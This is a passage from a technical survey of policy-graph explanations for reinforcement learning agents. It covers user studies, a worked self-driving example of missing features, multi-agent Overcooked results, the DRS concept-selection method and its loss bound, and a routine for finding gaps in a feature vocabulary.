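| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood a written description of the next action almost as well as the video, but with the description they were right only about half as often. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on the description, they were right 20.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. With the video, people were generally more accurate when they were more confident, so how well confidence predicts accuracy depends on the type of explanation.

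The study did not include a policy graph. The two most successful explanations were Towers's own, from the doctoral thesis *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025). That is a reason for caution about the ranking, but not about the finding that ratings and accuracy can differ widely. SySLLM's study found a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy for one agent.

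Ratings can also fail to show a real difference. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) compared two summaries of a team of robots in which each robot has its own policy. One was a diagram showing which robots do each task and which tasks must come first. The other consisted of separate graphs for each robot, adapted from CAPS and built from the same features.

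Twenty people used both summaries, in an order that varied between participants. They answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the diagram and 3.1 with the graphs, a statistically significant difference. But only their ratings for completeness differed significantly, out of seven scales that included understanding and satisfaction.

This result is only weak evidence against policy graphs for single agents. Many of the questions were about teamwork, which readers had to work out by comparing separate graphs. The diagram also came with a table of assignments and a list of rules about the order of tasks. As in the first CAPS study, the format may account for part of the difference.

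### What a better study would do

The most useful change to the user studies would be to vary the groups and the labels separately. Researchers could make four graphs of the same agent, using the groups from APG Gen and from CAPS, each with and without labels in words. They could then compare the labelled and unlabelled graphs to see how much the words help, and the two labelled graphs to see whether one method's groups are easier to use.

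Such a study would need more people. If the true accuracy were 70% with one graph and 55% with another, the study would need about 160 people per graph to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is nearly as many people as answered in the entire first CAPS study.

Testing whether grouping is useful at all would also help. In a pilot study, *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared abstracted records of an agent's runs with complete ones. Participants had to find the record that matched an animation, which tested whether simplifying the records made this easier.

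Researchers should draw the situations at random from new runs, with dozens from each of several environments. Short clips would show the car's speed and direction. Researchers could report results separately for situations where intuition misleads people, since a graph may be most useful there. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend moving beyond simple tasks such as Cartpole and grid worlds to environments closer to real applications.

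The questions should require more than finding an action printed on the graph. People could predict what the agent will do five steps later or, as Gyevnar and Towers suggest, choose which change to the situation would make it act differently. Researchers should score each answer separately against the graph and against the agent's real behaviour. If someone correctly reads "push left" from the graph but the agent pushes right, the error is in the graph.

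*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 37 people to receive explanations and 33 to go without, then tested how well they could identify the causes of an agent's failures. An evaluation of a what-if tool also needs a control group, which should have the same graph and the same amount of time, but not the tool. Both groups should answer the same confidence questions before and after, and rate their confidence in each prediction so that researchers can see whether people are more confident when they are right.

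Finally, user studies should include some faulty agents. Huang and colleagues tested critical states with one good agent and one bad one, but neither CAPS study did the same for policy graphs. Liu and colleagues plan to investigate whether CAPS can explain faulty agents. A study could count how many people approve the good agent and how many reject the faulty one, with and without the graph.

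## What the feature vocabulary leaves out

Mountain Car, which appeared in both CAPS user studies, has only two state variables, so ten predicates can cover them. A street scene contains far more, and the person who writes the features has to guess which parts affect the agent. The summary cannot include anything this person leaves out. What it shows instead depends on whether the features form the groups or only label them.

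### A car that brakes for pedestrians

For a self-driving car, McCalmone and colleagues suggest predicates such as "the car is moving fast", "there is a stop sign" and "car on the right". None of these mentions pedestrians. In this invented example, a car brakes whenever a pedestrian is near and otherwise drives on. Pedestrians often cross at stop signs, but the signs themselves have no effect on the car. The records contain 100 states:

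| | Pedestrian near (car brakes) | No pedestrian (car drives on) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 7 | 21 |
| No stop sign | 3 | 69 |

To keep the example small, the other two predicates are unrelated to braking and play no part in the graph.

If states are grouped by the predicates, the graph has one node for states with a stop sign and one for states without. The car brakes in 25% of the states in the first node and 4% of those in the second. In the graph, it seems to brake at random, although it follows a rule with no exceptions. The most common action in both nodes is to drive on, so the graph predicts 90 of the 100 actions correctly but is wrong whenever there is a pedestrian.

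APG Gen separates states by action first, so all ten braking states go into one node and every recorded action matches. But the reader can't tell from the features when the car brakes, and the node's description is just "the agent brakes". The transitions between nodes now seem random, because the car sometimes goes from driving to braking for no visible reason. A program that places new states by their features also puts them all in the driving node, because that node contains most of the recorded states with a stop sign and most of those without one.

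CAPS clusters the recorded numbers, which may include the distance to the nearest pedestrian even though no predicate refers to it. If the clustering tree splits on that distance, the graph predicts every action correctly, in new states too. But the labels can only use the predicates. If a label includes only predicates that are true in more than half of a node's states, the braking node is labelled "there is a stop sign". A supervisor would conclude that the car obeys stop signs, but it drove on in 21 of the 28 states that had one.

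| Method | Correct in recorded states | Correct in new states | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates, then groups | 90% | 90% | The car brakes at random, more often at stop signs |
| APG Gen | 100% | 90% | The car sometimes brakes, for no stated reason |
| CAPS | 100% | 100% | The car brakes for stop signs |

The most accurate graph has the most misleading label, since the car brakes in only a quarter of the states that fit the label. A fidelity test would not reveal this because the graph's predictions don't use the labels, but checking the label against all the records would.

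### Common gaps

Some kinds of information are especially easy to leave out:

- **Earlier steps.** An agent searching a building may pass a door because it has already checked the room. Its first and second visits look identical unless a feature records which rooms it has searched. If the agent's network has an internal memory, this information may not be in the recorded state at all.
- **Speed.** One video frame shows where a ball is but not where it is going. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to recognise features from images. In Cartpole, accuracy was at least 95% for most features, but only about 85% for some that involved velocity.
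- **Other agents.** A robot may stop because another robot is about to cross its path.
- **Relations between features.** "The ball is high" and "the paddle is high" do not show whether the ball is above the paddle. The key and door of matching colours are another example.
- **Useful thresholds.** If a car brakes for pedestrians within 20 metres, the feature "a pedestrian is within 50 metres" mixes braking with driving on. A program can find a better cut-off, but Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that this can produce predicates such as "sugar_high", with an arbitrary boundary that means little to the reader. Printing the number and its unit would help.

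### Agents that work with a partner

*Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when the predicates ignore an agent's partner. The agents played Overcooked-AI, the soup-making game from the fidelity tests, and a pair was trained for each of five kitchens. The basic predicates covered what the agent was holding, the state of the pot and the next move towards each kind of object. Other versions added what the partner was holding, the partner's compass direction, or both.

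Domènech i Vila and colleagues built each graph from 1,500 runs and had a second agent use it to choose actions in 500 new runs. If a situation was missing from the graph, this agent used a node that differed in one predicate, or acted at random if there was no such node. In most kitchens, the agent did not need the predicates about its partner, but it needed the partner's direction in the kitchen with separate areas, where the agents have to cooperate. The researchers conclude that predicates about the partner are crucial when a task requires cooperation.

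The later results from Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, suggest that the need also depends on the agent. Their figures imply these losses of reward when the second agent takes over:

| Kitchen and original agent | Basic predicates | Adding what the partner holds | Adding the partner's direction | Adding both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cramped room, pair trained together | 5% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
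| One cramped room, agent trained with a human-like partner | 24% | 14% | 10% | 3% |
| Separate areas, pair trained together | 5% | 4% | 3% | 5% |

In the kitchen with separate areas, the graph of an agent trained with a human-like partner lost the entire reward when it left out the partner's direction. For the pair trained together, the loss was only 5%. Perhaps agents that train together settle into a routine and need to respond to each other less.

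The last row also seems to conflict with the 2024 result. Both papers report an average score of 395.01 for the pair in this kitchen, so they probably used the same agents. But only the earlier paper found the partner's direction necessary. The two tests may have replaced different members of the pair.

Domènech i Vila and colleagues found that always taking the most common action in a node beat the original agents in two kitchens but failed in another. In that kitchen, choosing actions at random in their recorded proportions scored almost as well as the original agent. A graph that shows only the most common action also leaves out a clue for the reader. In the pedestrian example, both nodes would read "drive on", and the reader couldn't tell that the car ever brakes.

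More predicates make the graph bigger. Adding the partner's direction to the basic set multiplied the number of nodes by between 1.5 and 2.2, and the largest graph had 8,566 nodes. Nobody could read a drawing of that size, so the researchers wrote programs that answer questions from it. Even these answers can be long, and for one graph, the answer to when the agent performs the "interact" action was a list of 159 states.

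Domènech i Vila and colleagues summarise an earlier Cartpole test in which an agent acting from the graph succeeded about as often as the original agent (78.2% of runs, compared with 78.7%) but did not reproduce all of its behaviour. The correlation between the two agents' average cart movements was only 0.26.

### Summaries for teams

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that most work on explaining reinforcement learning covers single agents. Boggess's 2025 dissertation, *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, develops summaries for two kinds of team.

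For a centralised team, Boggess treats all the agents' actions as one joint action, so the summary includes what each partner does, though not necessarily what each partner sees or holds. The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent has six actions, two agents have 36 joint actions and five have 7,776.

Boggess and colleagues produce a diagram of tasks and cooperation for decentralised teams, in which each agent has its own policy. This diagram did better than separate graphs in the user study described earlier.

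### Choosing features from a larger bank

One response to the risk of omission is to write a long list of possible features and let a program choose among them. Raman and colleagues do this with Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), an algorithm designed for concept-based agents, which convert their input into yes-or-no "concepts" and choose actions using only those concepts. DRS selects at most k concepts from a bank of K candidates.

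The method starts from the Q-distance between two states, which is the largest difference in their action values for any one action:

D(s, s′) = max over actions a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error, ε, of a set of concepts is the largest Q-distance between two states that the concepts do not distinguish. If ε is small, every action has nearly the same value in any two such states.

A four-state example from the paper shows the difference between a good concept and a bad one. The states form a loop, and the agent can stay or move one step either way. States 1 and 3 give a reward of 1 per step, while 2 and 4 give nothing. The paper does not state the discount factor, but 0.9 reproduces its results and gives these action values:

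| State | Value of staying | Value of moving | Even number? | Divisible by 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 | No | No |
| 2 | 8.1 | 9 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 10 | 9.1 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 8.1 | 9 | Yes | No |

With the feature "the number is even", the agent can stay in the odd states and move out of the even ones. States that look alike have identical action values, so ε is 0, and the agent earns 9.5 on average. With the feature "the number is divisible by 3", states 1, 2 and 4 look alike. The value of staying differs by 1.9 between states 1 and 2, so ε is 1.9. To reach state 3, the agent has to move in all three states, even though staying would be better in state 1, and it earns about 9.1.

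Trying every possible set of concepts would take far too long for a large bank, so DRS turns the choice into an optimisation problem:

1. Record runs of a trained agent and estimate the value of every action in each recorded state.
2. Calculate the Q-distance for each pair of states.
3. Choose at most k concepts so that the pairs they fail to separate have the smallest possible total Q-distance.
4. Require the chosen concepts to separate at least a share ρ of the pairs in which the agent acts differently. The experiments start with ρ = 0.75 and lower it if no solution exists.

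This method evaluates concepts as a set, unlike the score in APG Gen. In the earlier example with the key and the door, FIRM gives each colour a score of 0, but DRS with k = 2 would select both because together they separate every pair of states with different values.

### How well the selection works

Raman and colleagues tested DRS in five environments, usually selecting a quarter of the concepts in the bank. They compared it with choosing concepts at random, with choosing those whose values varied most, and with a "greedy" method that, like APG Gen, scores concepts by how well they explain differences in value. When the agents received exact concept values, DRS beat the best alternative by 159% in Cartpole, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in the Atari game Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong.

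These percentages are relative, so a large gain can still leave the agent weak. With only two of the twelve Cartpole concepts, the score never exceeded 38 out of 100.

In MiniGrid, DRS consistently selected concepts about which way the agent was facing, while the greedy and variance methods did not. The right action in a given square may depend on the agent's direction, so a vocabulary based mostly on position would merge states that require different actions.

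The researchers also applied DRS to a set of bird pictures with 312 concepts, from which people had selected 112. DRS chose the same 112, and with only 80 concepts its accuracy stayed within 0.6% of the manual selection's. But choosing the concepts that varied most gave the same result, so this test does not show that DRS has an advantage.

### What the guarantee is worth

Raman and colleagues use a known theorem to limit how much reward an agent can lose by acting only on the selected concepts:

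loss in value ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor. In the four-state example, "the number is even" has an error of 0, so the theorem correctly guarantees no loss. For "divisible by 3", the limit is 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380, but the true loss is at most 0.9 and no state in the example is worth more than 10.

The limit grows rapidly as the discount factor approaches 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is 2 × 0.1 / 0.0001 = 2,000. If rewards are between 0 and 1, no state can be worth more than 100, so a limit of 2,000 excludes no possible loss. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require an ε of 0.00005 or less, which is unrealistic for values learned by a neural network. The theorem supports preferring a smaller ε, but it guarantees little about a particular vocabulary.

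The full optimisation also has a rule that makes DRS separate pairs in order of Q-distance, largest first. Raman and colleagues prove that with this rule and ρ = 0, DRS finds the smallest possible ε. They dropped the rule in the experiments because it was too strict, so the proof does not cover the version they tested.

That version minimises a total, which can hide a rare but serious difference. Leaving one pair of states with a Q-distance of 10 unseparated adds 10 to the total, while leaving twenty pairs with a distance of 1 unseparated adds 20. Given that choice, DRS would leave the single pair unseparated, even if one state has an empty road and the other has a pedestrian on it.

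### Applying it to an existing agent

A concept-based agent can use only its selected concepts, so a poor selection lowers its reward. A policy graph describes an agent that already exists. If the graph has no feature for pedestrians, a self-driving car still brakes for them and earns the same reward, and only the summary is wrong. The theorem could at best apply to a second agent that acts on the graph's features. It does not limit the errors in the graph's predicted actions or arrows.

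Q-distance is still useful because a program can calculate it for every pair of states in a node and show a supervisor the pairs with the largest distances. The calculation requires a value for every action, which some agents do not provide. Raman and colleagues spent under ten minutes training a separate network to estimate these values.

A summary also needs to give more weight to differences in the agent's actions. At the junction where two routes are equally long, a left-pointing sign and a right-pointing sign lead to different turns, but the two states have a Q-distance of 0. Only the requirement to separate states with different actions would keep them apart, and with ρ = 0.75 the program can still ignore a quarter of such pairs.

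No selection method can choose a concept that is missing from the bank. DRS does not detect the omission, because it first merges states that agree on every concept in the bank. A useful check is to compute ε for the whole bank on the original states before merging, since no subset can have a smaller error on the same records. If two states, one with a pedestrian and one without, agree on every concept but have very different action values, the bank needs a new concept.

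This check needs several records for each combination of concepts. Even a large bank of concepts can meet this requirement, because most combinations never occur. In Pong, only 1,951 combinations of 228 concepts occurred in 200,000 steps, an average of about 100 records each.

### A routine for finding gaps

These steps combine ideas from the methods above:

1. Save the complete states as well as the features. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recommend this because the choice of features may change later.
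2. Look for nodes with mixed actions. In an APG Gen graph, look for states with the same features in nodes with different actions. In a CAPS graph, also check whether a node's label fits many states where the agent does something else.
3. Compare pairs of states that have the same features but different actions, starting with the largest Q-distances. Look for something in the complete states that consistently differs.
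4. Add a feature for that difference and rebuild the graph, including its labels.
5. Test the new graph on new runs.

In the pedestrian example, step 2 finds 28 states with a stop sign, and the car brakes in seven of them. Comparing the complete states shows that a pedestrian is near in those seven and in none of the other 21. Adding the feature "a pedestrian is near" separates the actions perfectly and gives the braking node an accurate label.

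An agent that takes different actions in the same node may be responding to something outside the vocabulary, or just choosing at random. In one Overcooked node, for example, an agent holding a dish moves right 80% of the time and tries to pick up an onion 20% of the time, which has no effect because its hands are full. If an agent outputs action probabilities, its policy entropy helps to distinguish the two explanations. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested an agent that always acted at random and found that, whatever predicates they used, its action entropy stayed between 2.54 bits and the six-action maximum of 2.58.

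With few records and many variables, step 3 can pick out a difference that is due to chance, as with the constant features in APG Gen's groups. A simulator provides a better test. If the car stops braking when only the pedestrian is removed, the new feature describes a real cause of its behaviour.

The retest should compare how well the old and new graphs predict actions. Comparing how well each predicts its own next node is unfair to a graph with more nodes, because there are more possible next nodes. Domènech i Vila and colleagues combined these two predictions in one error score. Adding both partner predicates raised that score from 650.5 to 745.5 in the kitchen with separate areas, even though they found partner information most important there.

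Looking for mixed actions can also miss long periods of unexplained behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues plotted an agent's intentions during one Overcooked run and found about 80 steps in which none of their listed goals applied. Both pots contained finished soup, but the agent had no plate because its partner kept passing onions instead, and getting a plate was not one of the listed goals.

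The routine works only if the missing feature varies across the recorded runs. If no pedestrian appears in any recorded run, the car never brakes and no node looks mixed. People who know the task can suggest situations to add, such as a child running into the road or a cyclist at night.

Some distinctions may also be too complex for a short list of features to express. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of chess, where even the best automatic choice of features would lose information that an explanation needs. A move can depend on the exact arrangement of many pieces, and a predicate such as "the king is safe" covers positions that require very different moves.
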